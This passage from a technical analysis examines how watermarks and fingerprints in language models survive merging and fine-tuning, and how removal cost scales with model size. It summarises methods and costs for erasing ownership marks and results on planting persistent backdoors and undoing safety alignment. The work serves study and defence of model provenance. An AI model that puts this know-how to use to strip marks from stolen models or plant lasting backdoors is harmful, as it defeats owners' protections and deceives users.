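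The thief could make relatives by fine-tuning the stolen copy in two different ways, but both would carry the mark. If the two rounds of fine-tuning change the weights by *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, the equal average is

*B* + *m* + (*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>)/2

and *m* keeps its full size. Scharff and colleagues tested this with their maths and German specialists, both descended from a model with the distilled green-list mark. They allowed false alarms on 1% of unmarked text. On English text, specialist training had already cut the detection rate from 98.7% to about 35%, and merging left it at 34.8%. On maths text, however, the specialists had rates of 21.4% and 25.0% and the merged model only 8.3%. The algebra describes the weights, and a model's outputs don't always change in proportion to them.

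### Trigger marks under merging

Published results on trigger marks conflict. Zhang's team merged marked copies of Llama 2 7B with WizardMath, a maths specialist, giving the marked model between 40% and 60% of the weight. Instructional Fingerprinting and UTF disappeared at every ratio they tried, but Chain & Hash kept 60% of its answers when the marked model had 40% of the weight and 80% at equal weights.

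*KinGuard* (2026) used the same two models and found that merging quickly erased both Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash. In *CTCC* (2025), Chain & Hash was the most fragile mark and failed even when the marked model had 80% of the weight. On Mistral, *ForgetMark* (2026) reports that Chain & Hash faded fast while Instructional Fingerprinting partly survived, and *DNF* (2026) also found Instructional Fingerprinting much more robust.

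The choice of base model may account for some of this. Instructional Fingerprinting vanished from Llama 2 but partly survived in Mistral, the same split that *EverTracer* found with fine-tuning. The disagreement over Chain & Hash is harder to explain, since two of the teams merged the same pair of models. The teams may have planted it with different strengths, which also seemed to affect whether it survived fine-tuning. Until these differences are explained, neither owners nor attackers can reliably predict whether either mark will survive a merge.

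Several newer marks did well in their designers' own tests. *KinGuard* teaches the model a body of knowledge and tests for the mark by questioning the model about it. Its success rate stayed near 100% at every merging ratio. *ForgetMark* makes the model unlearn selected content. The mark survived merging across a broad range of ratios, but further fine-tuning gradually brought the content back and weakened the mark. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) protects a string of bits with an error-correcting code, which can recover the whole message when some bits are wrong. With 40% of the weight on the marked model, most of the bits survived four merging methods on three families of models, and the code could repair the rest.

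### Training a text watermark to survive merging

Scharff and colleagues include merging in the training that adds the watermark. At each step, they average the current model with the unmarked base, giving the current model a random share between 10% and 100%. They then adjust the current model so that the average produces watermarked text. This took about six hours on eight GPUs, three times the GPU-hours of the ordinary method, which took four hours on four GPUs.

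Special training made some marks much more likely to survive merging. When the marked model was merged in equal shares with the unmarked base, the detection rate of the ordinary secret-sequence mark fell from about 90% to 2%, while that of the specially trained version stayed at about 87%. For the green-list mark on Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller model, special training raised the detection rate after an equal merge only from 27% to 45%. When the marked model's share was 30%, the training made little difference (9% against 14%).

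Xue's team also trains its watermark to withstand changes to the weights by simulating small steps towards forgetting it. Merging the marked model in equal parts with the unmarked model still lowered the detection rate from 0.990 to 0.569, and raising the unmarked model's share to 70% lowered it to 0.308.

Attackers can also choose the merging method. TIES, for example, keeps the largest weight changes and drops the rest instead of averaging everything. In Scharff's tests, even the ordinary green-list mark remained detectable in 70% to 82% of samples after a TIES merge with the unmarked base. But *From Bits to Beliefs* reports that several competing marks degraded sharply under TIES-based merging, so no single method is best at preserving every mark.

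A mark trained to survive merging can still be weak against fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on maths or German reduced the detection rate of Scharff's merge-resistant green-list mark in English text from 98% to about 35%, as it did for the ordinary version. Merging the two fine-tuned models raised the rate to 47% in English text and 53% in maths text, higher than in either model alone. This fits the formula for merging two related models that both carry the mark, since averaging their weights halves the changes from each round of fine-tuning and leaves the mark at full strength.

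### The cost of each operation

A weighted average of two models takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or 3*N* operations. Training on *D* tokens takes 6*ND* operations, so the ratio of merging to training is 1/(2*D*), which is 2.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> for Llama 2 7B. The merge needs about as much arithmetic as generating one and a half tokens, and a computer would spend longer reading the files than doing the arithmetic.

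Rounding the weights by a fixed rule also takes negligible compute. Tools that check the result on sample text take more. Running 300,000 tokens through the model, at 2*N* operations each, takes roughly 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> of the training compute. All these ratios fall as 1/*D* because the work per weight is fixed.

But for most text watermarks, an operation that takes 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> of the training compute produces a smaller model that still has its mark. Gloaguen's 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text took about 80 times as much compute, but they weakened the marks far more and still cost less than a dollar, so an attacker would have little reason to prefer the cheaper operation.

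For merging, the ratio also leaves out the cost of the second model. This is reasonable when a related model without the watermark is free to download, but if the thief would have to train one from scratch, merging saves nothing.

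## Comparing removal in small and large models

Whether the cost ratio falls as models grow depends mainly on whether *a* is below 1, where the number of tokens needed for removal grows as model size to the power *a*. Most language model experiments so far used models with about seven billion weights, but estimating *a* requires results from more than one size.

### The experiment that would settle it

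To measure *a* directly, experimenters would plant the same mark at the same strength in every model of one family. They would then fine-tune each model until the owner's test failed, trying several learning rates at each size and keeping the run that needed the fewest tokens. The slope of a log-log plot of removal tokens against model size would be *a*.

For a fair comparison, all the models would need to lose the same amount of quality when their watermarks are removed. *SAME* (2026) tested a watermark against the mismatched-data attack from Zhang's team and found that models lost more usefulness when the mark was suppressed more strongly. If the small model is allowed to lose 15% of its performance and the large one only 5%, the small model's mark will look easier to remove than it is.

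The experimenters would also have to test for the watermark repeatedly during fine-tuning. Bakshi and colleagues did this for Llama 2 7B, measuring detection every 500 steps. Taking similar measurements for six or seven model sizes, until the watermark was gone, would probably be enough.

Estimating *a* accurately depends more on testing a wide range of model sizes than on measuring any one size precisely. If the measured ratio of removal tokens between the largest and smallest models is wrong by a factor of two, the error in *a* is ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the size ratio. That error is 0.63 for a threefold range of sizes, 0.33 for an eightfold range and 0.14 for the Qwen2.5 family, which runs from 0.5 to 72 billion weights.

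The cost is modest. At the H800 speed and price assumed earlier, fine-tuning all seven Qwen2.5 sizes on a billion tokens each would cost about $1,800. Using five learning rates, with three runs at each, would raise that to about $26,000, plus the cost of inserting the watermarks and testing for them.

A limited search of recent papers found no study from 2026 or earlier that has done this. Nasery and colleagues suggest future research on scaling laws for how well models retain such knowledge. There are only partial comparisons, most of them made for other reasons.

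### Erasure from 125 million to 13 billion weights

Zhang and colleagues cover the widest range of model sizes. Besides their main tests on 7B models, they removed watermarks from OPT-125M and from LLaMA 13B, which is 104 times larger. The trigger success rate fell from 100% to 0% in OPT-125M and from 89% to 0% in LLaMA 13B, and perplexity after the repair was lower than before the attack.

However, the small model had a Chain & Hash mark and the large one had a UTF mark. The team also adjusted the learning rate and the number of passes for each mark. They used at most 21,000 samples on any model, counting repeats.

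That figure is an upper limit on what LLaMA 13B needed. If *a* were 1, OPT-125M would have needed at most about 200 samples, counting repeats, but nobody tested whether so few would work. The result is therefore consistent with *a* = 0, meaning the same removal budget at both sizes, but it doesn't rule out *a* = 1.

Zhang's team tested whether fewer samples would be enough on three 7B models. Training on 100 mismatched samples removed UTF. Instructional Fingerprinting still had a success rate of about 40% after 100 samples and 14% after 200, and reached 0% only at 300. A comparison across model sizes would require repeating this search at other sizes and counting tokens processed instead of distinct samples.

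### Trigger marks after the same fine-tuning

Other studies fine-tune models of several sizes in the same way and compare how much of the mark remains. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network that converts a description of a trigger mark into the LoRA matrices that plant it. They made ten marked copies of each of 15 models, which had 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and fine-tuned every copy for three passes over a dataset. They conclude that smaller models are slightly vulnerable, while models with 3 and 7 billion weights keep nearly all their marks.

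The counts barely support this. Of the 150 copies, 146 kept their marks. The four that lost them were one copy each of Qwen 0.5B, Llama 1B, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, so half were among the largest models. All four were base models, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca. The instruction-tuned models, including a version of Qwen 0.5B, were fine-tuned on medical conversations and lost no marks. The choice of data may have mattered more than size, but four losses are too few to be sure of that either.

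Their test is also lenient. It compares 100 answers to the secret prompt with 100 answers to an ordinary one, and counts the mark as surviving if the first set is significantly closer to the preset answer, so a much weakened mark could still pass. *From Bits to Beliefs* has a similar problem. Nearly all the bits of its mark survived instruction tuning on one 3B and two 8B models, so the experiment can't show which model would have lost its mark first.

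Nasery and colleagues came closest to running the ideal experiment. They embedded Perinucleus marks in Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each model for two passes over Alpaca. With 8,192 marks, about half or more survived at every size. With 1,024 marks, the smaller models kept a larger share than the 8B model, which surprised the researchers.

Equal survival after equal fine-tuning suggests an *a* near 0, and better survival in small models suggests a negative *a*. But small differences in survival can correspond to large differences in removal tokens. On the 8B model, the share of surviving marks fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of fine-tuning samples. If each tenfold increase in samples lowers survival by 20 percentage points, a model with survival ten points higher needs about 3.2 times as much fine-tuning to fall to the same level. Between 1B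 and 8B, that difference corresponds to an *a* of 0.55.

A gap of that size may well exist. With 8,192 marks, the 1B model kept close to 50%, while the 8B model kept over 60% in the main experiment. The sign of *a* would then depend on how many marks the owner plants. One possible reason is crowding, since 8,192 marks amount to eight times as many per weight in a 1B model as in an 8B model. Nasery's team found that models learn each mark less firmly when they hold more of them, which leaves more marks close to being forgotten.

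It is unclear what counts as "the same mark" in models of different sizes. Each model generates its own preset answers, chosen to be plausible for that model. Fewer answers survived in an 8B model when they had been generated by the 1B and 3B models. An experimenter therefore has to choose between identical answers, which suit some models better than others, and different answers that suit each model equally well.

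### Backdoors in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model, and it works the same way as a trigger mark. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three small models, so that a secret string of tokens made the models refuse to answer. They planted the backdoors using the task of judging whether a film review is positive, then fine-tuned the models for three passes over 5,000 clean examples of the same task. The table gives the backdoor's success rate before and after this fine-tuning.

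| Method of planting | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare tokens | 100% → 70% | 87% → 4% | 46% → 0% |
| Trigger optimised for success | 100% → 91% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 4% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69% → 48% | 49% → 53% | 53% → 54% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

P-Trojan, the team's own method, picks a trigger for which training on the clean task also reinforces the backdoor.

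The second row appears to show that larger models forget much faster, but the implied rate can't hold as a general law. If forgetting were exponential, the fall from 91% to 4% would mean that the 1.5B model forgot 34 times as fast as the 0.5B model, which gives an *a* of about −3.2. Doubling a model's size would then cut the removal tokens to about a ninth, and a backdoor in a 7B model would disappear almost immediately.

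The next stage of the experiment also contradicts it. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on maths and programming, the large difference between them disappeared. The optimised trigger then worked 15% of the time in the 0.5B model and 17% in the 1.5B model.

Trigger length confounds the comparison because it was 3 tokens for the 0.5B model, 10 for the 1.5B model and 15 for the Llama model. The fixed trigger also worked less than half the time in the 1.5B model before removal, so its complete loss there is partly because it was poorly planted.

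The direct edit showed the opposite trend, keeping about 70% of its initial success rate in the 0.5B model and all of it in the 1.5B model. But its initial rate was higher in the smaller model, and the final rates differed by only six percentage points.

P-Trojan still had a success rate of at least 99% at every model size after the maths and programming stage, but for the two larger models that stage included 2,000 clean film review examples to preserve the original skill. Without them, the rate in the 1.5B model was 67% instead of 100%. The 0.5B model apparently kept its 99% without them, so P-Trojan might persist better in the smaller model if both were trained the same way.

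### Text watermarks in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Gloaguen and colleagues embedded the distilled green-list watermark in both GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. GPT-2 is a 2019 OpenAI model whose smallest version has about 124 million weights. The table gives detection rates on news text when the detector wrongly flags 5% of unmarked text.

| Training after marking | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.99 |
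| Web text, 500 steps | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Web text, 2,500 steps | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Maths, 500 steps | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Maths, 2,500 steps | 0.66 | 0.55 |

On web text, Llama lost more of its watermark in 500 steps than GPT-2 did in 2,500, so the larger model needed less than a fifth as many tokens to reach the same detection rate. If the GPT-2 model was the smallest version, *a* would have to be below about −0.4.

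The gap of 52 percentage points is too large to be explained by the number of test samples, 1,000 for GPT-2 and 100 for Llama, but the way Gloaguen's team planted the watermark could explain more of it. The team used the training settings of Gu and colleagues for both models, but describes the GPT-2 run in one place as about 40 million tokens and in another as 2,500 steps of about 60,000 tokens each, or 150 million. The Llama run used about 164 million tokens. Relative to its size, the smallest GPT-2 would have had roughly 13 to 50 times as much training on the watermark as Llama. This could matter, because GPT-2 copies trained on the watermark for about 9 billion tokens kept a detection rate of 0.97 after the same 500 steps.

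GPT-2 also writes less predictable text, with a median perplexity of 30.7 when watermarked, against 6.6 for Llama, so a watermark can more easily shift its word choices towards green words. Both watermarks started near the maximum detection rate, but GPT-2's may have exceeded the detection threshold by much more, so it could weaken as much as Llama's and still be detected.

The learning rate was apparently the same for both models, which also complicates the comparison. Developers usually train small models at higher rates than large ones, so the same rate may have been relatively low for GPT-2. An attacker who chose the best rate for each model might find a much smaller gap. Gloaguen's team doubts that its GPT-2 results carry over to larger models.

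A comparison across papers would be even less reliable. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a GaussMark version of Qwen3 4B on web text for 1,000 steps and still detected the watermark in 73% of samples, with false alarms on 1% of unmarked text. Gloaguen's team detected GaussMark in only 48% of samples from Llama 2 7B after 500 steps, even with a more lenient threshold. The watermark again seems to survive fine-tuning better in the smaller model, but Zhao's team deliberately used strong noise for that test.

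The results can be much closer when one team applies the same procedure to two models. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) fine-tuned two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE and one from DeepSeek, on web text for 1,000 steps. The detection rate for the distilled green-list mark fell to 17.2% in OLMoE and 18.6% in the DeepSeek model. The rates were 38.5% and 37.2% for GaussMark, and 60.4% and 65.5% for the paper's own mark, which works through selected experts. OLMoE has about 7 billion weights and the DeepSeek model probably has at least twice as many, so the similar rates would fit an *a* near 0.

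Models can differ even when they are the same size. After identical fine-tuning, Shekhar and colleagues detected OpenStamp more than twice as often in Llama 2 7B as in Mistral 7B. If two models differ in both family and size, comparing them can't show how much of the difference in results is due to size.

### What the comparisons imply for *a*

The table takes each result at face value and gives the main reason to doubt it.

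| Comparison | Sizes | Implied *a* | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched data, Zhang and colleagues | 125M and 13B | Fits 0, but 1 is possible | Different marks and no search for the minimum at each size |
| Perinucleus, 1,024 marks, Nasery and colleagues | 1B to 8B | Below 0 | Most marks survived |
| Perinucleus, 8,192 marks, Nasery and colleagues | 1B to 8B | 0 or somewhat above | Smaller models are more crowded |
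| Generated marks, Chen and colleagues | 0.5B to 7B | Unknown | Only four losses in 150 |
| Optimised trigger, Cui and colleagues | 0.5B and 1.5B | Far below 0 | Different trigger lengths, and the gap later vanished |
| Direct edit, Cui and colleagues | 0.5B and 1.5B | Above 0 | Different starting rates |
| P-Trojan, Cui and colleagues | 0.5B and 1.5B | Unknown | No loss at either size after clean-up |
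| Green list, Gloaguen and colleagues | GPT-2 and 7B | Below 0 | Different families and amounts of planting |
| Three text marks, *WoE Wrote It?* | Two mixture-of-experts models | Near 0 | Different families |

None of these comparisons gives evidence that *a* is 1 or more. Most of the informative ones would fit values from slightly below 0 to about 0.5, in which case the cost ratio would fall as models grow. This conclusion is weak because the only result from a model above 7B or 8B, except possibly the DeepSeek one, is a single erasure at 13B, and frontier models are far larger.

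### Better retention does not mean a rising ratio

Some of these papers conclude that watermarks are more robust in larger models because more of them survive a fixed amount of fine-tuning. Even when more survive, removing a watermark from a larger model can take a smaller share of that model's training compute than it would for a smaller model.

Suppose that removing a mark takes 20 million tokens for a model with one billion weights and 40 million for one with ten billion. Fine-tuning both on 20 million tokens would remove the mark from the small model but not from the large one. But at 20 training tokens per weight, the developer trained the large model on ten times as much text, so the cost ratio falls from 0.1% to 0.02%, and *a* is 0.3. The ratio would stay level only if removal from the large model took 200 million tokens.

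Better retention in a larger model therefore shows only that *a* is above 0. Even if the 7B models of Chen's team had clearly retained their watermarks better than the 0.5B ones, *a* would have been 1 only if they had withstood 14 times as much fine-tuning. Their experiment couldn't have shown this because it gave models of every size the same number of passes over the data.

Researchers could test the ratio more simply, without finding the minimum number of removal tokens, by fine-tuning each model on the same fraction of its own training tokens and comparing how much of the mark is left. If the fraction is 0.01% and each model was trained on 20 tokens per weight, that is 2 million tokens for a 1B model and 16 million for an 8B model. With planting, learning rates and loss of quality properly matched, the cost ratio is probably falling, at least over that range of sizes, if the larger model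 keeps less of its mark, and probably rising if it keeps more.

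## What studies of forgetting predict for larger models

Few experiments have compared how marked models of different sizes lose their marks, but many have measured how models forget other things. A mark is usually one of the last things a model learns, so it may fade similarly to safety training or a late batch of text. None of these studies tested a watermark, so they give only indirect evidence about *a*. Their results also conflict. Some suggest that the cost ratio falls as models grow, but one, applied literally to a watermark, implies that the ratio rises steeply.

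### Why behaviour learned from little data may go first

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model most easily loses what it learned from the least data. The paper offers this as an explanation of why alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, wears off so easily. It treats training as data compression. The better a model predicts the next token, the fewer bits it needs to encode a text, so training it to predict also trains it to compress. A model of limited size can't compress every dataset perfectly, and it saves the most bits by favouring the largest one.

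"Language Models Resist Alignment" proves that as the amount of further fine-tuning data grows, a model gets worse at compressing its alignment data *k* times as fast as it gets worse at compressing its pre-training data, up to a constant factor. Here *k* is the amount of pre-training data divided by the amount of alignment data. Llama 2 7B was pre-trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and training the green-list watermark into it took about 164 million, so *k* would be about 12,000 for that watermark. A little further training could then remove the watermark while barely affecting the model's general abilities.

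The proof assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are far more common than the rest, and that this distribution has the same shape in every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory. The proof also requires *l* to be much smaller than 1. It is 0.05 for the 8.2 million tokens of web text that hid most of the green-list mark. But Instructional Fingerprinting plants its mark with at most 60 examples, so fine-tuning on 52,000 samples makes *l* roughly 870, which the theorem doesn't cover.

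The proof also shows how fast the alignment data suffer, and this doesn't support a falling ratio. When *k* is large, the damage is roughly proportional to *l*/*k*, and the amount of alignment data cancels out:

*l* / *k* = further fine-tuning data / pre-training data

For a watermark, the right-hand side is the cost ratio, *R*/*D*. Removal at a given cost ratio would therefore do the same damage at any model size, and *a* would be 1 for models trained on 20 tokens per weight.

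This follows from the proof's simplifying assumption that the model trained on all three datasets mixed together, so the order of training makes no difference. In such a mixture, halving the share of the alignment data takes as much new text as the model has already seen. Real fine-tuning comes last and has far more influence than its share of the data would suggest. The web text that hid most of the green-list mark amounted to only 4 millionths of Llama's training data. The theorem may explain why late additions are fragile, but it is a poor guide to how many tokens it takes to remove them.

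### Faster reversion in larger models

The experiments by Ji's team are better evidence for a falling ratio. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews or answering safely, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. The models quickly lost much of the original behaviour, and then the loss slowed. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost it faster at first and more slowly later. The team saw the same trend with a different training method and when they swapped the two behaviours. They also tested a 72-billion-weight Qwen model, but only to show that the effect exists at that size.

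Ji and colleagues attribute the early drop to the model returning to its pre-trained behaviour, and say the drop slows later because the model is already close to that behaviour. If the owner added the watermark after pre-training, an attacker needs only the early drop to remove it, because the pre-trained model had no watermark. A faster early drop in larger models would then mean that removing the watermark takes fewer tokens as models grow, so *a* would be below 0.

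However, the second round of training directly opposed the first. Fine-tuning on web text similarly opposes a text watermark but not a trigger mark, so these results probably apply more to text watermarks.

In another of the team's tests, the tendency to return to an earlier state was no stronger in the larger model. The team saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers and later copies on earlier copies' answers. The error was lower in the second case in all 27 comparisons, but the average gap was 0.024 for Llama 2 7B and 0.022 for Llama 2 13B. The team leaves the question of how much the effect grows with size to future work.

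In a follow-up, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied which training examples push an aligned model back toward its pre-trained behavior. They fine-tuned two aligned models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 3,000 harmless examples each, chosen by gradient size, which measures how strongly an example would change the weights. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards and the distance (KL divergence) between each fine-tuned model's predictions and those of the pre-trained model.

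| Examples | Qwen: harmful requests | Qwen: distance | Llama: harmful requests | Llama: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 2.1% | – | 3.2% | – |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 4.9% | 0.68 |
| Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 9.8% | 0.55 |
| Large gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 15.1% | 0.51 |

The same number of examples did very different amounts of damage, so a fair measurement of *a* has to use equally effective data at every size. The models that lost the most alignment ended up closest to their pre-trained state. This supports the idea of reversion, but it can't show whether size matters, because both models are about the same size.

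### Evidence that larger models forget less

Two studies from 2022 appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) trained image classifiers to recognise five kinds of object and then five others. While learning the second set, a network with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first, while one with 86.7 million weights lost less than 0.5%.

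Larger networks forgot less only when they had been pre-trained on a large collection of images. Among networks trained from scratch, the larger ones forgot about as much as the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that large pre-trained networks forget less partly because their internal representations of different classes overlap less, so learning one class disturbs the others less. If this applies to language models, it might help a trigger mark survive later training, because the mark's strange prompts can have representations of their own. It would help a text watermark less, because the watermark affects the same word choices that later training adjusts.

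Ramasesh and colleagues also saw less forgetting with scale in preliminary tests on language models, but the improvement was not as steep. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes the evidence since then as mixed. Theorists have proved that larger models forget less in linear regression, but no such theory exists for practical networks. In one earlier experiment, longer training removed the benefit of size. The paper's own results suggest that the effect of size depends on how much a network's internal representations change during training.

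The second 2022 study, *Memorization Without Overfitting*, is more relevant to language model watermarks. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) studied models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights. To measure forgetting, they showed a partly trained model a batch of new text once, then continued its ordinary training. The share of tokens in the batch that the model predicted correctly fell quickly, then levelled off. It levelled off at a higher share in larger models.

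A floor matters to an owner because more training of the same kind will never remove a mark if the evidence for it levels off above the detection threshold. But the measure used by Tirumala and colleagues can't separate memory from skill at prediction. It counts a token as memorised whenever the model ranks it first, and a better model gets more tokens right even in text it has never seen. The batch also came from the same collection as the rest of the training text, so some of the higher floor in larger models is probably due to better prediction.

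### Learning quickly and remembering for long

The same study found that larger models also memorise their training text in fewer passes. This faster learning can reduce the number of tokens needed to remove a watermark, even though slower forgetting can increase it.

Suppose that the evidence for a mark starts at strength *S*, that the owner's test fails when it drops to *T*, and that each removal token removes a small fraction *λ* of what remains. Then

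*R* = ln(*S* / *T*) / *λ*

If *S* is ten times *T*, *R* is 2.3/*λ*. A larger model that learns the attacker's text twice as fast might also lose the mark twice as fast, which would double *λ* and halve *R*. If it lost the mark half as fast, *λ* would halve and *R* would double. Faster learning also helps the owner, because the same planting leaves a stronger mark, but doubling *S* raises *R* by only 30%. Real forgetting slows down more than this formula allows, so the formula is only a rough guide.

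| Possible advantage of a larger model | Effect on removal tokens |
|---|---|
| Learns the attacker's text faster | Fewer |
| Learns the mark more firmly from the same planting | Slightly more |
| Retains the mark longer | More |
| Retains its pre-training knowledge longer | Fewer, because it needs less repair |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. The model learns the mark after pre-training but before it trains on the attacker's text. Evidence that large models keep their pre-training knowledge is therefore useful to the attacker, unless the mark is equally durable.

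Learning and forgetting may also be closely linked. Kalajdzievski (2024), *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, used LoRA to fine-tune the chat version of Llama 2 7B on instructions and on recent news. Forgetting, measured by how far the model's predictions moved from the original's, rose almost linearly as the model got better at the new data. Kalajdzievski infers that when larger models forget more, it is mainly because they fit the new data better. If a larger model reaches a given fit with fewer tokens, it would also forget with fewer tokens, which again suggests an *a* below 0. But Kalajdzievski measured only one model size.

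### Formulas for forgetting

Kalajdzievski also fitted a formula for forgetting after *n* training steps, with *P* the number of weights that LoRA trains:

forgetting = *s* − *c* [(*u*/*P*)<sup>α</sup> + (*v*/*n*)<sup>β</sup>]<sup>ρ</sup>

For the instruction data, *u* is about 388,000, *v* is 23.6, α is 0.035, β is 0.147 and ρ is 7.7. The other two constants, *s* and *c*, set the scale. Each run lasted 260 steps, or about 4.3 million tokens. By this formula, LoRA at rank 256 needs about 105 steps to cause as much forgetting as rank 8 causes in 260. If a watermark fades along with the model's other predictions, the faster forgetting at higher rank would help explain why LoRA takes more tokens than full fine-tuning to weaken it. The formula can't give *a*, because *P* is the number of weights trained, not the size of the model.

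Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, did vary model size. They trained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned each on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from twelve kinds of text. They measured forgetting by the rise in the model's loss (its prediction error) on pre-training text:

rise in loss = *A* *U*<sup>β</sup> / [(1 + *Bp*)*N*]<sup>α</sup> + *E*

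*U* is the number of fine-tuning tokens, not counting repeats, and *p* is the share of pre-training text mixed in with them. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. *N* is in the denominator, so larger models forget less. For the rise in loss to stay constant as models grow, *U* has to grow as *N*<sup>α/β</sup>.

If this formula also described how a watermark fades, *a* would be α/β. For OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, α is 0.32 and β is 0.15, so *a* would be about 2.1. If removing a watermark from the model with 334 million weights took a million different tokens, removing one from the model with 1.27 billion weights would take about 17 million. Bethune's team trained the two models on 33 billion and 100 billion tokens, so the cost ratio would rise from 0.003% to 0.017%. For the other kinds of text, α/β ranges from 1.7 to 5.3, so the ratio would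 rise for all twelve kinds.

This calculation is valid only if models of every size make the same number of passes over the fine-tuning data, since *R* counts repeats and *U* doesn't. The formula would also have to hold for models much larger than 1.27 billion weights. Most importantly, fine-tuning would have to erase a watermark in step with the model's pre-training knowledge, because the formula measures the loss of that knowledge.

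That last condition probably fails. If *a* is 2.1, Llama 2 7B should need about 5,500 times as many removal tokens as the smallest GPT-2, but its green-list mark faded to the same level with less than a fifth as many tokens as GPT-2's. The two marks differed in how thoroughly Gloaguen's team had embedded them, among other things, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20,000-fold.

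The formula is more useful for estimating how much quality an attacker loses. Larger models can take more fine-tuning before their general abilities suffer, which helps the attacker. Bethune and colleagues also found that adding a little pre-training text to the fine-tuning data limits forgetting. For OpenWebText2, a mixture with 1% pre-training text cuts the part of the loss that depends on model size by about 60%. An attacker may not have the owner's text, but similar public text might partly substitute for it.

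### Models trained on very many tokens

Training a model of the same size for longer may change this. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pre-training were always better. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one trained on 1.5 trillion.

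To find out why, they trained much smaller models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. They explain this with a simple linear network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. If *σ* is the strength of a newly learned pattern, *d* the width of the network and *γ* the size of the noise, learning the pattern changes the error after noise by at least

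(2*dγ*² − *σ*)*σ*

This is positive once the network is learning patterns weaker than 2*dγ*². Each new pattern then increases what noise can damage by more than it increases accuracy.

If longer training also makes a watermark more fragile, *R* would fall as training gets longer, and the cost ratio would fall faster than 1/*D*. Ji's team found evidence consistent with this in TinyLlama, a small model whose developers released copies from several points in training. Copies with more pre-training lost a newly taught behaviour faster, over ranges from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and from 2 to 3 trillion. The theorem in the same paper implies the opposite, since with more pre-training data the same fine-tuning should do less damage to what the model learned from the alignment data. General fragility may explain the result better than a pull towards the largest dataset. The learning rate could also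 explain it, because it falls during pre-training and so differs between copies from a single run. Springer and colleagues noted this problem with their own OLMo copies and removed it in their smaller experiments.

Fragility would also somewhat reduce the quality of the attacker's model. A lower learning rate limits the damage, but in image classifiers, low learning rates often left the watermark in place too. If removal did as much harm as instruction training did to OLMo-1B, the 3-trillion-token model would end up no better than a fine-tuned model with half as much pre-training. The ratio of removal cost to training cost would double if measured against that cheaper model, but the ratio is only a few millionths, so doubling it would hardly deter anyone.

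Springer's team saw no such decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That may be because larger models are more resistant to it, or because this one hadn't trained long enough. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500 tokens per weight, and the larger model had reached only about 430. If the threshold depends on tokens per weight, the 7-billion-weight model would reach it only at about 17.5 trillion tokens.

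## Can owners make removal cost grow with the model?

Researchers planted most of the marks described so far in finished models, using little compute. An owner could use more compute to plant a mark, or start earlier, during pre-training. To keep the cost ratio level as training runs grow, either approach would have to increase the tokens needed for removal in proportion to the training tokens. Meta used 7.5 times as many tokens to train Llama 3 70B as Llama 2 70B, so a mark that took 8 million tokens to make undetectable in the older model would have to take 60 million in the newer one.

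### Embedding a text watermark for longer

Gloaguen and colleagues tested longer embedding of the distilled green-list watermark in GPT-2. The short version, already compared with Llama 2 7B, is a finished GPT-2 trained on the watermark for either 40 million or 150 million tokens. The long version was trained the same way for about 9 billion tokens. They also trained a copy from random weights for about 9 billion tokens, so it learned the watermark along with everything else. The table gives detection rates on news text, with 5% of unmarked text falsely flagged.

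| Later fine-tuning | Short | Long | From random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Web text, 500 steps | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Web text, 2,500 steps | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Maths, 500 steps | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Maths, 2,500 steps | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

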